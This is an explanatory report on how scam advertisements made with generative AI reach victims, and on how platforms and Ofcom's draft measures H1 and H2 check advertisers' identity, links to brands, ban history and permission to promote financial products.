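# Advertiser verification as a control on AI-generated fraud

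## How scam advertising works and what AI changes

A scam advertisement is a paid advertisement used to commit or set up a fraud. It may offer an investment with guaranteed returns, or a closing-down sale at a shop that never existed. Fraudsters, like honest businesses, advertise on social media and search services because the platforms find the people most likely to respond. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, now lets fraudsters make these advertisements cheaply and in large numbers.

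Platforms can check an advertisement for signs of fraud or of synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered, whether honest or fraudulent. They can also check the advertiser. Advertiser verification means checking, before or while advertisements run, which person or organisation is behind an advertising account, whether they act for the business shown, and whether they have permission to promote financial products. How much either approach can achieve depends on how a scam reaches its victim and which parts of that process AI has changed.

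### Paid advertisements and everything else

Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 1* (2026), the first part of the UK communications regulator's draft rules, sets out the legal test for a "fraudulent advertisement" in the UK. Regardless of how the content looks, the platform must receive payment or other consideration for showing it, and a contract must govern the systems that place it. The content must also amount to one of the fraud or financial-services offences in the Online Safety Act 2023. Ordinary user posts on social media fall outside the definition.

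Much fraud also happens without paid advertising. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported in November 2025 that someone had taken over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used her name to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. A former colleague lost C$40,000. Nobody bought an advertisement, so checking advertisers could not have prevented the scam. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, calls such scams "organic". An internal presentation from December 2024 put the number of organic scam attempts at 22 billion a day, on top of 15 billion showings of scam advertisements. If those estimates are roughly right, paid advertising accounts for about 40% of the scam attempts that Meta's users meet.

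The boundary is blurred in places. A user can write a post and then pay to "boost" it beyond their followers, and Ofcom leaves it to the platform, in the first instance, to decide whether the result is still user-generated content. Users themselves can rarely tell. When Ofcom showed people six examples and asked which were paid advertisements, 3% got all six right. ("Ad fraud", confusingly, is something else: it means inflating clicks or views to cheat advertisers.)

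### From account to payment

In 2025, fraudsters used Instagram advertisements to draw small investors into fraudulent WhatsApp groups. The scheme used AI-generated videos of Abby Joseph Cohen, an investment strategist known for her years at Goldman Sachs (Fortune, 2025).

The fraudster first needs an advertising account with a payment method attached. Scripts can fill in names, photographs and contact details for many new accounts at once. Some fraudsters seize an honest advertiser's account instead (account takeover). A brand often has a parent account with individual accounts beneath it, and an agency may run accounts for several brands. The person operating an account may therefore not be the business it advertises, so knowing that person's name may not identify the business.

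The fraudster then sets up the advertisement, which consists of a video, some text, a link, and instructions about whom to reach. On a search service, those instructions are keywords. One respondent told Ofcom that fraudsters target words such as "mortgage" and "investment", which lead them to people already looking for something similar.

The platform stores the advertisement before it goes live, and a platform that runs its own advertising system can review it during that time. The review covers the advertiser as well as the content. Meta's software calculates the odds that an advertiser is committing fraud, and according to the internal documents that Reuters obtained, the company bans an advertiser only when its systems are at least 95% certain. A small advertiser could be flagged at least eight times for promoting financial fraud before Meta blocked it.

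An auction then decides who sees the remaining advertisements. Each time someone opens a feed or runs a search, the platform's software compares bids from advertisers who want to reach that person. Search services match bids to the words of the query and typically charge when the user clicks. In 2024 Meta began using its fraud estimates in the auction, so that advertisers who looked suspicious but fell below the 95% threshold had to pay more to win. These "penalty bids" give Meta conflicting incentives, because it sells fewer scam advertisements but earns more from each one. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that testing showed a fall in scam reports and a slight fall in advertising revenue.

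Meta personalises advertisements to match a user's interests, so a person who clicks on one scam advertisement is likely to see more of them.

Clicking the advertisement opens either a web page, called a landing page, or a chat. A landing page might imitate a trading service and ask for contact details, and the fraud then continues elsewhere. In Ofcom's survey, 24% of people who had interacted with a potentially fraudulent advertisement said a scammer contacted them afterwards, most often by email, followed by phone.

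In the last stage, the criminal tricks the victim into sending money, which UK banks call an authorised push payment scam. Investment schemes made up 38% of losses from such scams in the first half of 2025. The advertisement may have disappeared long before the victim pays. About a fifth of users in Ofcom's survey took from a few days to more than a month to realise that the advertisement they had engaged with was fraudulent.

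### Who can see what

Someone could break this chain at four points, and nobody has a full view of all four.

| Point of intervention | Who could act | What they can see | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The platform, or the intermediary where the advertiser registered | Identity details, payment method, spending pattern, overlaps with other accounts | What the advertiser intends to do |
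| Advertisement | The platform's reviewers and software; users who report it | Images, text, link, the brand or person on show | Whether the endorsement or offer is real |
| Landing page | The platform, web hosts, security firms | The page that loads for their scanner | The page that loads for the victim, if the fraudster uses cloaking to show reviewers a harmless one |
| Payment | The victim's bank or payment firm | Payer, recipient, amount | The advertisement that started it |

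How much a platform can see of the top two rows depends on how it sells its ad space. In an "owned-and-operated" system, or walled garden, one company runs the auction, the buying tools and the service where the ads appear. It knows which accounts want to advertise and can check the accounts and their ads before the ads run.

In the open-display market, by contrast, an advertiser or its agency registers with a demand-side platform, which bids on its behalf. A supply-side platform collects bids from many such buyers and may pick the winner. The service that displays the advertisement may not know who the advertiser is, and may not see the advertisement before its users do. It can still choose which advertising intermediaries to work with and give them blocklists, but a company further up the chain, with which the victim has no relationship, has to check the advertiser's identity. Ofcom found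 from its formal information requests that some of the largest services use both routes.

### How large the problem is

Fraud is the most common crime in the UK. Ofcom cites an official estimate of about 4.4 million cases in England and Wales in 2025. The Home Office put the economic and social cost of fraud against individuals there at £9.2 billion for the year to March 2024. These totals cover every kind of fraud. Most data on fraud cases does not record whether a paid advertisement was involved, so Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Annex 8* (2026) estimates this from a survey.

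About 30% of respondents had ever engaged with a fraudulent paid advertisement, and 26% of those had lost money, or 7.8% of all respondents. Applied to 46.3–51.6 million users, that rate gives 3.6–4 million victims. The survey set no time limit, so Ofcom spread the total evenly over 20 years to get 181,000–202,000 victims a year. At an average loss of £1,137 each, they lose about £206–230 million a year. Adding a monetary value for damage to victims' wellbeing brings the harm to £399–445 million, and adding costs to businesses, the public sector and wider society brings it to £726–809 million.

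The 20-year window probably makes the annual number of victims too low, because it reaches back to about 2004, the year Facebook launched, when hardly anyone could have seen a scam advertisement on social media. Halving the window would double the annual number, and Ofcom acknowledges that its alternative methods give significantly larger totals. The average loss is also uncertain, because it depends heavily on a few large losses. Two-thirds of those who lost money lost less than £100, while the under 4% who lost £10,000 or more account for roughly half of the average.

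The most cited global figures come from Meta documents that Reuters reported, and people often confuse three of them. Meta's users were shown "higher risk" scam advertisements, meaning those with clear signs of fraud, 15 billion times a day. Meta's annualised revenue from these advertisements was about $7 billion. Meta also projected internally that $16 billion, or about 10% of its 2024 revenue, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods combined, including illegal casinos and prohibited medical products.

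Meta disputes the projection. Stone called it "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it had counted many legitimate advertisements. He said the company later arrived at a lower number, but declined to disclose it. In a statement quoted in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, the company put fraud at less than 10% of revenue, without giving an exact figure. Stone also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months, though reports include only what users notice and bother to flag. As Platformer observed, no platform publishes how common scams are on its service, so outsiders cannot confirm Meta's account or compare the company with its rivals.

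Outsiders can measure scam advertising in Europe because transparency rules there oblige Meta to disclose more. In *The Scam Ad Machine*, Corrons, Karabeyli and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.5 million advertisements on Meta's platforms in the EU and UK over 23 days and found that 31% pointed to a scam, phishing or malware link. They work for Gen, which sells security software and benefits if the problem looks large. According to *Meta scam ads*, published by Gen's consumer brand Norton, the same advertisements drew 304 million of 10.76 billion views, or just under 3%. The scam advertisements were numerous, but each reached few people, with about 67 views on average compared with more than 1,000 for each of the others.

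Gen's count works out to about 13 million scam ad views a day in the EU and UK, while Meta's own figure is 15 billion a day worldwide. The gap is too wide to be explained by geography. The two figures rest on different definitions and data, so neither can be used to check the other.

### What AI makes cheaper

Advertisements that each reach only a few dozen people are profitable only if they cost almost nothing to make. Generative AI makes them that cheap, though Gen's figures do not show how many of the advertisements used it. One safety technology firm told Ofcom that the price of cloning a voice fell from more than $10,000 to a few dollars within a year. AI-generated voices can also fool listeners, who mistook them for real speakers 80% of the time in a study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

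Celebrity endorsements were already common in scam advertising. Famous figures featured in the "vast majority" of the alerts that the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's advertising watchdog, sent to platforms in 2024, according to The Star's *Celebrity deepfake scam ads were most reported to watchdog in 2024* (2025). AI has removed most of the work of adapting a scam to a new audience. A fraudster can keep the script and change the face, the language or the news channel. During Canada's 2025 election campaign, Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues identified more than 40 Facebook pages sharing AI-generated advertisements that posed as news stories, as described in *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams*. Some of the advertisements they observed contained deepfake videos in the style of news segments. AI also makes it faster to replace advertisements that are removed. When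 a platform takes one version down, a fraudster can make another in a few minutes, and it can differ enough that software doesn't match the two.

Several platforms offer advertisers their own generative AI tools for making advertisements. Ofcom wants platforms that offer such tools to test whether fraudsters could exploit them.

How many scam advertisements use AI is much less certain, and the measurements from 2025 and 2026 are weak. The ASA's *A year in scams* reports that 10 of the 169 alerts sent in 2025 (6%) concerned deepfake videos, all for cryptocurrency scams. But the ASA adds that "many more" of the advertisements and websites appeared to use AI in some form, and its alerts depend on what the public happens to report.

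American data has a similar gap. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted AI separately for the first time in its report for 2025. Of more than a million complaints, 22,364 had a link to AI (SecureWorld, 2026, *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*). AI-assisted investment fraud accounted for $632 million in losses, about 7% of the $8.6 billion that IC3 recorded for investment fraud (iTnews, *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*). The FBI said the AI figures could be understated. Victims have to notice the AI before they can mention it, and they are less likely to notice a better fake. The complaints also span every channel, not only advertising. Next year's count will probably be higher, but the increase will also be hard to interpret. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points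 out that raw incident counts mix people's readiness to report with the spread of the technology and the harm it does per use.

Surveys give higher numbers. In Ofcom's 2024 data, 43% of UK online adults said they had come across a deepfake in the previous six months, and 45% of those had seen one in a scam advertisement. But these figures count people who believe they saw a deepfake, and people are bad at judging whether advertisements are genuine. Ofcom showed respondents a fake advertisement in which a public figure repeatedly said that he did not do advertisements; 23% thought it was genuine and another 18% were unsure.

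So the evidence supports saying that AI is common in scam advertising and has made it cheaper. It does not support any particular percentage.

### What fraudsters still have to buy

A convincing video is useful to a fraudster only if people see it, and AI does not supply the audience. To reach one through advertising, the fraudster still needs an account that the platform will accept, a working payment method, and enough money to win ad auctions. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2025) describes 63 scam advertisers that together ran more than 150,000 political ads on Meta's platforms and spent $49 million, an average of nearly $800,000 each. Many of them used deepfakes of American politicians to promise fictitious government benefits. Meta received the money and was in a position to ask the advertisers who they were.

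A small number of buyers also appear to be behind much of the scam advertising. Ofcom reports that in a study by Gen, ten advertiser entities accounted for 56% of the scam advertisements, using many short-lived pages. Checking who pays for advertisements may therefore involve far fewer reviews than checking the content of millions of them, provided the names behind the payments are real. Criminals already use generative AI to fabricate identity documents and get past checks at financial institutions, and they could try the same on an advertising platform.

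Detection does not rely on what advertisers declare, but it must keep up with advertisements that cost almost nothing to replace. Finding AI in an advertisement also does not settle whether the offer is a fraud, since honest advertisers use the same tools. Is it more workable to control who may buy advertising, or to detect what is false in the advertisements?

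## Checking who an advertiser is

Platforms use the word "verification" for several checks that establish different facts about an advertiser. Banks run similar checks, called "know your customer" (KYC), in which they establish who a customer is, estimate the risk that the customer poses, and look more closely if the risk changes. To control who buys advertising, a platform has to find out four things about the buyer.

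| Question | Typical evidence | A scammer who would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: is this a real, identified person or firm? | Passport, driving licence, company registration document | One who registers a genuine company |
| Link: does the account holder act for the business advertised? | Work email address, control of the business's web domain, confirmation from a client | One who openly advertises a fraudulent business of their own |
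| Ban history: has the platform banned this person before? | A payment card, phone number or device that matches a banned account | One whom no platform has caught, or who uses all new details |
| Risk: does the account resemble those that scammers open? | Speed of sign-up, location, stolen details, type of product | One who behaves like an ordinary small business |

A platform can confirm that a company exists without establishing that the advertiser belongs to it. Over three days in late January 2024, people who searched Google for the phone network Lyca Mobile saw advertisements that led to a copycat site built to steal card details. In *Scammer bypasses Google search as verified advertiser*, written for the consumer group Which?, Cavaglieri reported that Google had verified the advertiser as "Vodafone Finance Management". Companies House, the UK's company register, listed a Vodafone subsidiary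 under that name, but the advertiser had no connection with Vodafone. Google did not tell Which? what steps it had taken. As far as Cavaglieri could establish, its process confirmed that the company details were real but did not check whether the advertiser belonged to the company.

### Ofcom's draft measure

Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 3* (2026) describes a fuller set of checks, called draft measure H1. It would apply to the largest social media and search services, and Ofcom plans to finalise it by mid-2027, according to the law firm Wiggin.

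Each platform would have to write a policy for checking advertising accounts, apply it consistently and review it at least once a year. It would also publish a summary of the policy, too general for fraudsters to use as a guide. The platform could run the checks in any order but would have to finish them before UK users saw any of a new account's advertisements. If another company places the advertisements and the platform cannot run the checks itself, Ofcom expects it to use "all reasonable endeavours" to have a version of them applied.

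H1 directly addresses link, ban history and risk. It has no separate identity requirement, so a platform would establish who someone is only where that helped answer one of those three questions.

### Proving a link to the business

To check an account holder's connection to a business, the platform first needs to know which business the account will advertise. It can ask the account holder, look at the profile that will appear beside the advertisement, or read the first advertisement before it goes live. The account holder then has to prove the connection, and one who cannot is not allowed to advertise to UK users. A supermarket that advertises many brands of food only has to show that it is the supermarket. Ofcom gives six example methods for checking the connection, and platforms can use these or others.

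In a one-time passcode check, the platform sends a short code to an email address or phone number that belongs to the business. It might take these contact details from the firm's website or, for a financial firm, from the public register of authorised firms. Typing the code back shows that the account holder can read messages sent there, but not that the firm authorised them to buy advertising. A former employee whose mailbox still works would pass. The source of the contact details matters even more. If the platform takes them from a website that the applicant built, the code shows only that the applicant controls contact details they supplied themselves.

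A company-register match connects the account holder's legal name to a current officer of the company, or to a document that names the account holder. Anyone can look up a director's name, so the match is worth little until the platform has confirmed that the account holder is that director. Ofcom points platforms to a government guide on proving identity for this step. Even a sound match is limited, because the person who buys a company's advertising is often not one of its directors, and a register entry shows only that a company exists, not that it is honest. Registering a company is also much easier in some countries than in others.

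The corporate card check relies on a payment card in the company's name. The first digits of the card number identify the issuer and show whether the card is corporate or personal. The platform can then compare the billing address with the issuer's records, ask for the security code, and make a small charge to confirm that the card works. Passing these checks shows that the account holder can use a working business card. But the first digits don't identify the company that holds the card, so linking it to a particular business depends on matching the name or address. A stolen card could also pass if the fraudster has all its details.

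To check that an account holder controls a web domain, the platform generates a unique code that expires after a set time. The account holder adds the code as a line of text, called a TXT record, to the domain's entry in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. The platform then looks up the entry to confirm that the code is there. Only someone who controls the domain's settings can add the code, so the check is good evidence of a link to the brand when the platform already knows the brand's real domain. If the applicant chooses the domain, passing the check is poor evidence, because a fraudster controls their own lookalike site.

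Some people advertise only for themselves, for example to sell a single product. The platform has no separate business to link them to, so it checks their legal name. It then knows whom to hold responsible if the product never arrives, but it has not confirmed that the product exists.

Agencies need a different check because they may act for dozens of clients. Under vouching, the platform contacts at least one client and asks it to confirm the relationship or supply a contract. Ofcom would let the platform infer from one confirmed client that the agency probably acts for the rest. This saves work, but an agency with one real client and several impersonated ones would pass. H1 partly addresses this gap elsewhere by treating an agency's sudden move to a better-known brand as a reason to check again.

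Few platforms seem to make checks of this kind. *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity* (Gurley and Allen, 2026) reports Ofcom-commissioned interviews with people who had worked on fraud inside platforms. The interviewees said one of the biggest challenges was proving that someone has authority to act for a company, partly because several people in a firm may legitimately have it. One interviewee, with six years' experience, said platforms do not generally make companies prove that they control an asset, or connect an advertising account to a web domain.

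Checking that account holders are linked to whoever they claim to represent also prevents only some kinds of impersonation. Ofcom expects the check to work best where a fraudster opens an account in a brand's name, and to prevent only some cases where the deception is in the advertisement's content. For example, a deepfake might show a television presenter recommending a trading site. The account holder may work for the site and be able to prove it. The presenter has no connection with either, but the platform will find that out only if it treats the presenter as someone the account claims to represent.

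### Why Ofcom does not require identity documents

Platforms could use passports or driving licences for several of these checks, but Ofcom does not require them, mainly because ways of proving identity are likely to change. The UK government has proposed a digital driving licence and a voluntary digital ID scheme, and newer methods may work better or require less of advertisers.

The purpose of the measure also favours flexibility. A passport identifies the account holder, but preventing impersonation fraud requires checking whether that person may act for the brand. A code sent to the right mailbox is better evidence of this than a passport. However, advertisers are harder to trace without identity documents, because a platform that has confirmed only an email address and a card may not know the name of the person it bans.

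The evidence that H1 would reduce fraud is indirect. Ofcom relies on the practitioner interviews, on platforms' own statements about their checks, and on the use of know-your-customer (KYC) checks by banks and phone companies. It does not cite a measured fall in scam advertising at a platform that adopted the H1 checks.

### Recognising banned advertisers

Under H1, platforms would collect information about every new account holder and compare it with their records on people they have banned. Useful information includes names, email addresses, phone numbers, payment details, locations and IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections).

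In Ofcom's example, a platform confirms each applicant's phone number and email address with a passcode, and their payment card with a small charge. One applicant's card matches the card on a banned account. The platform blocks the new account and records the applicant's new phone number and email address, which makes further attempts to return easier to detect. The platform should refuse an account linked to a banned holder even if other people on the account have clean records. If it suspects a link but cannot confirm it, it should restrict the account.

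Partial matches between accounts are common because honest people also share and change details such as IP addresses. Someone who moves house gets a new IP address, and a family business may run one account from several homes. The practitioners whom Gurley and Allen interviewed said that one signal is never enough. They were most confident that a removed advertiser had returned when an account's device, IP address and payment details all matched those of the removed account. Small variations on an old email address are another clue. Prepaid cards and other disposable payment methods weaken the check, and the interviewees suggested refusing them.

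The list of banned advertisers leaves out anyone who has received warnings but no ban, so its usefulness depends on how willing the platform is to ban people. According to Gurley and Allen's interviewees, a platform may ban a user for one piece of plainly illegal content yet keep one who has posted 15 pieces of fraudulent content. Platforms can widen their lists by sharing information, for instance through the Global Signal Exchange, which organisations use to send each other signs of possible fraud.

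### Risk indicators and account restrictions

Most new fraudsters won't be on a ban list, so under H1, platforms also look for signs that an account may post scam advertisements. Ofcom lets each platform choose which signs to look for, based on the fraud it finds on its service. All new accounts would go through a first check, and those that raised a concern would go through a second.

A program can fill in a form much faster than a person, so a platform might, for example, time each registration and add a test that is hard for software to pass. It might also ask advertisers whether they intend to advertise medical products, then check whether those who do act for a registered pharmacy or online doctor. It might compare contact and payment details with databases of stolen ones. If an advertiser claims to represent a British company but operates the account from abroad, the platform might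 look up the company.

None of these signs proves fraud. H1's response is therefore to let the advertiser in on limited terms. An account restriction under H1 takes one or more of these forms:

- a daily or weekly spending limit
- a limit on how many people see the advertisements, or on how many advertisements the account can post
- less choice over which groups to target
- no access to formats that are harder to moderate, such as video
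- review of each advertisement before it goes live

Google already restricts some accounts under a policy it calls "limited ad serving". How much a restriction helps depends on how the fraudster works. The scam advertisements in Gen's European data each reached few people, so a cap on views per advertisement would hardly affect them. A limit on the number of advertisements, or on total spending, would do more if the fraudster could not open more accounts. Matching advertisers against banned account holders makes extra accounts harder to open, which is a good reason to combine it with these limits.

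A restriction should last until the platform is satisfied that the risk has gone. Ofcom warns that fraudsters may behave well while they know a platform is watching, so a fixed probation period would be easy to wait out. Restrictions can also hold back honest new businesses, which may want to spend heavily in their first weeks. The practitioners gave this as one reason platforms hesitate to act against new accounts.

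### When to check again

An account that passed every check in January may be in different hands by June. H1 therefore asks platforms to say which events will trigger a repeat check. Ofcom's examples include:

- signs that someone has taken over the account
- a change in the kind of advertising, such as a first advertisement for financial services
- a change in the business that the account advertises
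- an agency's move to a much better-known brand
- new activity after a long silence
- a new link to another account, or a new account name

Ofcom would also let platforms decide when to check accounts that existed before the rules. Platforms could check these in stages, starting with the riskiest, as banks do with existing customers.

### A fake bank advertisement

Suppose a fraudster wants to advertise a savings bond in the name of Harrow Vale, a fictional well-known bank. The fraudster forms a company called Harrow Vale Bond Services Ltd, recruits a director with a genuine passport, and buys a domain that contains the bank's name. The advertisement shows the bank's logo and an AI-generated newsreader.

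The identity check raises no problem. The company is on the register, the passport is real, and the names match.

The same link check can pass or fail this advertiser, depending on which business the platform checks against. If the platform asks the account holder which business they represent, they can truthfully name their own company and prove the link with a passcode, a company card or a DNS record. If the platform looks at the advertisement, it will find the bank's name and logo and should ask for proof of a link to the bank. A code sent to an address on the bank's own domain would never reach the fraudster.

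The platform can pick the right business only if it recognises the bank in the advertisement, so a link check needs some of the content analysis used to detect fraud. The fraudster can make this harder by first running a harmless advertisement for a budgeting guide and adding the bank's logo a few weeks later. Under H1 the change of business should trigger a repeat check, but only if the platform notices the change.

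Checking an advertiser against banned accounts will stop a careless fraudster who reuses a card from one of them, but it will find no match for a new company with a new card and phone number.

The risk check is a last chance to catch the fraud. The platform might decide that a new account advertising savings products needs review before each advertisement goes live, and a human reviewer would probably recognise the bank. Looking up the company on the register would not help, because the company is registered. A separate licence check would show whether the company has permission to promote financial products.

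### What platforms check now

Identity checks for advertisers began with political advertising. In 2018, after Russian operatives had bought Facebook advertisements aimed at American voters around the 2016 election, Facebook and Google began to require proof of identity from people who bought US election advertisements. Both companies also put those advertisements in a public, searchable database called an ad library. The aim was to let voters see who was paying. Ofcom notes that X still uses identity checks to certify political advertisers.

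The political rules also showed that an account can stay approved after the campaign it was approved for. One of Gurley and Allen's interviewees described a local politician who gained approval to run political advertisements, then abandoned the account after the campaign without deleting it. Such accounts attract fraudsters because nobody is watching them and their history looks authentic. The rules did not keep scammers out of political advertising either, as Campaign for Accountability's findings about Meta's platforms show.

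Google later extended identity checks well beyond political advertising. Organisations submit a registration document and individuals a government photo ID, and the name on the form must match the document exactly. Google's *Advertiser Verification*, a help page on failed applications, adds that the company generally does not accept digital IDs and asks for photographs or scans of physical documents. Ofcom chose to avoid this kind of dependence on present-day documents.

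Google's second check, on business operations, comes closer to checking the advertiser's links. According to Google's *Verify your business operations*, it covers the advertiser's business, its products or services, and its relationships with other businesses. Not every advertiser has to complete it. In a 2024 version of its guidance, Google said that an advertiser who had passed the identity check needed to do nothing more unless notified.

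After Google requests the business operations check, the advertiser has 30 days to complete it and can keep running advertisements in the meantime, so a short-lived scam could be over before the deadline. Google said in 2024 that it might pause some accounts as soon as verification began, which would stop those accounts from advertising during the check. Google can revoke verified status and suspend the account if an advertiser gives false information, according to *Advertiser verification*, its main page on the programme. Users can look up an advertiser and its advertisements in the Ads Transparency Center, Google's ad library.

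Meta decides which advertisers to verify based on risk. *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) says Meta may ask advertisers to verify because of where their advertisements appear, because they have broken its rules before, or because scammers often abuse the type of advertisement they run. Meta wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March. When The Record asked why the target was not 100%, Meta said verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". It expects the remaining revenue to come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop.

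Meta has rejected universal verification, which would require every advertiser to pass an identity check. This spares small businesses some paperwork, but Meta has to judge which advertisers are risky before it knows who they are. A fraudster who passes for a low-risk small business may never have to show an identity document.

Meta requires different evidence from advertisers in different countries. Under its transparency programme, a person who advertises or pays for an advertisement has to verify their identity with government-issued ID. In Thailand, advertisers who meet Meta's risk criteria have to verify who benefits from an advertisement and who pays for it (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*). Users can find both names under "Ad info". In India, investment advertisers also have to give their registration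 with the securities regulator, or verify in another way if they are exempt. These details appear on the advertisement (Meta, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Advertisers Targeting Users in India*).

A named beneficiary is useful only if each account has just one advertiser. Meta prohibits companies that build ad-buying tools from combining several advertisers in one account unless they meet set conditions or Meta approves it in writing (Medina, 2026, *Updating Our Transparency Requirements for Ad-Buying Solutions*).

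Microsoft, which sells advertising on its search engine Bing, asks individuals for documents that prove their identity. TikTok's practice is harder to establish from independent evidence. Ofcom's *Behavioural Audit of Services with Advertising Functionality* reports results from accounts opened on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, YouTube, Google and Bing in October and November 2025, but it does not link those results to particular platforms.

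On four of the seven platforms, an advertiser could progress to running advertisements after giving a phone number, an email address or a payment method, with no sign of further checks at that point. Three had mandatory verification with a deadline. One made new business pages wait 24 hours before advertising, and another gave accounts a temporary "registered" status without formal verification. The researchers never published an advertisement, so Ofcom acknowledges that they may not have triggered checks that respond to spending or suspicious activity. The audit is still good evidence about when checks happen. H1 would put them before the first advertisement, but on most of these platforms an advertiser could start first and finish the checks later.

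### Why a "verified" badge can mislead

In late September 2025, people who searched Google for "call Three" or "Three mobile help" saw advertisements offering 24-hour support from the phone network Three UK. Tapping one started a phone call. When a researcher from Which? rang one of the numbers, the person who answered pretended to work for Three and asked for an email address and a Three password.

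Which?'s *Scammers are hiding behind Google's ‘click-to-call’ ads* describes advertisers that Google had verified. It quotes Andy Cooney of Marcode, a firm that monitors search advertisements for impersonation, who said that Google's verification proves only that a real company is behind the account. Marcode earns money from brands that worry about impersonation, but Cooney's description fits the evidence that Google asks for. Google removed the advertisements and suspended the accounts after Which? reported nine advertisers.

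In a similar case on 30 April 2024, an advertiser that had passed Bing's identity checks ran an ad above the real British Airways website with a phone number that did not belong to the airline. Cavaglieri warned in *3 new ways scammers target you on Bing and Google* that the word "verified" may give people a false sense of security.

The label accurately describes what the platform checked, but a user who sees "verified" beside an advertisement for Three will probably think Three placed it. Ofcom likewise says that a badge could increase the risk of impersonation fraud if the platform has not confirmed the advertiser's link to the brand.

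It is less clear how many people rely on badges. In a survey for Ofcom's *Online Paid-for Advertisements Research* (2026), 4,285 UK adults judged an advertisement that came from an account with a blue tick and showed an apparently AI-generated picture of a celebrity under arrest. Only 7% thought it was genuine. Of those, 37% gave the tick as a reason, which made it the most common reason, but they were under 3% of all respondents. In follow-up research with 30 people, few treated a verified label as the main reason to trust an advertisement, and some no longer trusted badges because people can buy them.

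In the same survey, 38% of respondents said the fake Lyca Mobile advertisement from January 2024 was genuine and 37% said it was a scam. Most of those it fooled pointed to the web links, though a few people in the follow-up research assumed that a search service would vet its advertisers. When Ofcom asked participants what would help, they suggested stricter verification, including identity and business registration checks, but the advertiser behind the Lyca Mobile advertisement had already passed a check of that kind.

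## Checking who may advertise financial products

Harrow Vale Bond Services Ltd, the fictional company behind the fake bank advertisement, was properly registered but did not have permission to promote savings bonds. In the UK, anyone can look this up in the Financial Services Register, where the financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), lists the firms it has authorised. A licence check compares an advertiser with that list before its advertisements run.

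### The UK rule on financial promotions

Section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 restricts who may communicate a financial promotion, which is an invitation or inducement, made in the course of business, to engage in investment activity. Unless an exemption applies, an authorised firm must issue the promotion or approve it. Breaching this restriction is a crime under section 25.

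Most of the exemptions are in a separate order from 2005. Some cover promotions to wealthy people or experienced investors. The FCA told Ofcom that exemptions will rarely apply online, because many require an advertiser to select its audience more precisely than a mass-market platform allows. An investment advertisement on social media is therefore probably illegal if no authorised firm has made or approved it.

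The Online Safety Act lists the section 25 offence as a fraud offence. A paid advertisement that breaches section 25 can therefore be a "fraudulent advertisement" under UK law even if the investment exists and nobody loses money.

This gives a platform a yes-or-no test. Suppose an advertisement offers a bond that pays 6% a year. The platform only has to look up the firm to find out whether it may make the offer. Checking whether the offer is true would mean investigating the issuer, and the rate itself would be little help, since a careful fraudster can promise less than an honest firm pays. The lookup gives the same result whether or not the advertisement uses AI, because a flawless deepfake of a newsreader does not get a company onto the Register and an honest bank is not removed for using an AI-generated actor.

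Authorisation does not prove that a firm is honest. The FCA says in *Reducing and preventing financial crime* (2024) that it has acted against firms and individuals who "dishonestly abuse their regulated status". But an authorised firm has a known address, a supervisor and a licence it can lose, and most scam advertisers have none of these.

### Ofcom's draft measure H2

Ofcom's draft measure H2 would have the largest social media and search services carry out this check before showing UK users a financial advertisement. H1 would let platforms decide when to check older accounts, but H2 would cover every account, new or existing, that wants to advertise financial products. Ofcom's proposals are not yet final, but the Home Office and the Treasury backed them at the start of December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny* (2026).

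Each platform would first decide which financial advertisements it accepts and from whom. Ofcom defines these as paid advertisements that promote, or could promote, a financial product or service. Such products and services include investments, loans, insurance, pensions, debt advice and many cryptoassets.

Once the platform finds a financial advertisement, it asks the advertiser for its legal and trading names, registered address, website, phone number, corporate email address and firm reference number, the FCA's identifier for an authorised firm. It looks up the number on the Register, by hand or through an automated connection, and compares the other details with the entry. It then emails a code to an address at a domain that fits the firm's registered contact details. The account may advertise financial products only if the details match and the advertiser returns the code.

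The platform also searches the FCA's Warning List, which names firms and individuals that the FCA believes may be operating without authorisation. The list had about 18,000 entries in April 2026, but it will not yet include new fraudsters. Searching by name alone can miss an entry because of an abbreviation or a missing "Ltd", so Ofcom suggests also searching by address, phone number and website. The platform refuses any advertiser it finds on the list, though the advertiser can appeal.

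Some advertisers are on neither list and may still be advertising legally. The possible results are:

| What the platform finds | What H2 would have it do |
|---|---|
| The firm is on the Register and has returned the code | Allow the account to advertise financial products, and check again if something suggests that its status has changed |
| The advertiser is on the Warning List | Refuse |
| An authorised firm has approved the advertisement | Confirm this with that firm, then allow that advertisement only |
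| The FCA has registered the advertiser as a cryptoasset business | Check the registration |
| The advertiser claims an exemption | Ask for documents that show the exemption applies |
| None of these | Treat the advertisement as suspected fraud and send it to moderation |

The cases in the middle rows take the most work to check and give fraudsters the most opportunity to lie. The FCA told Ofcom that fraudsters describe promotions as "FCA-approved", or add a line such as "for high-net-worth investors only" without meeting the conditions. When an advertiser says an authorised firm has approved its advertisement, Ofcom suggests that the platform check the firm's details on the Register, require the firm to pass verification too, and get the firm's written confirmation of the approval. The cryptoasset row will change on 25 October 2027, when certain cryptoasset activities will require full authorisation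 and the exemption that lets registered businesses promote them will end.

A platform can avoid these cases by accepting only authorised firms, as many already do. This simplifies the test but excludes some lawful advertisers. Ofcom treats the restriction as the platform's commercial choice.

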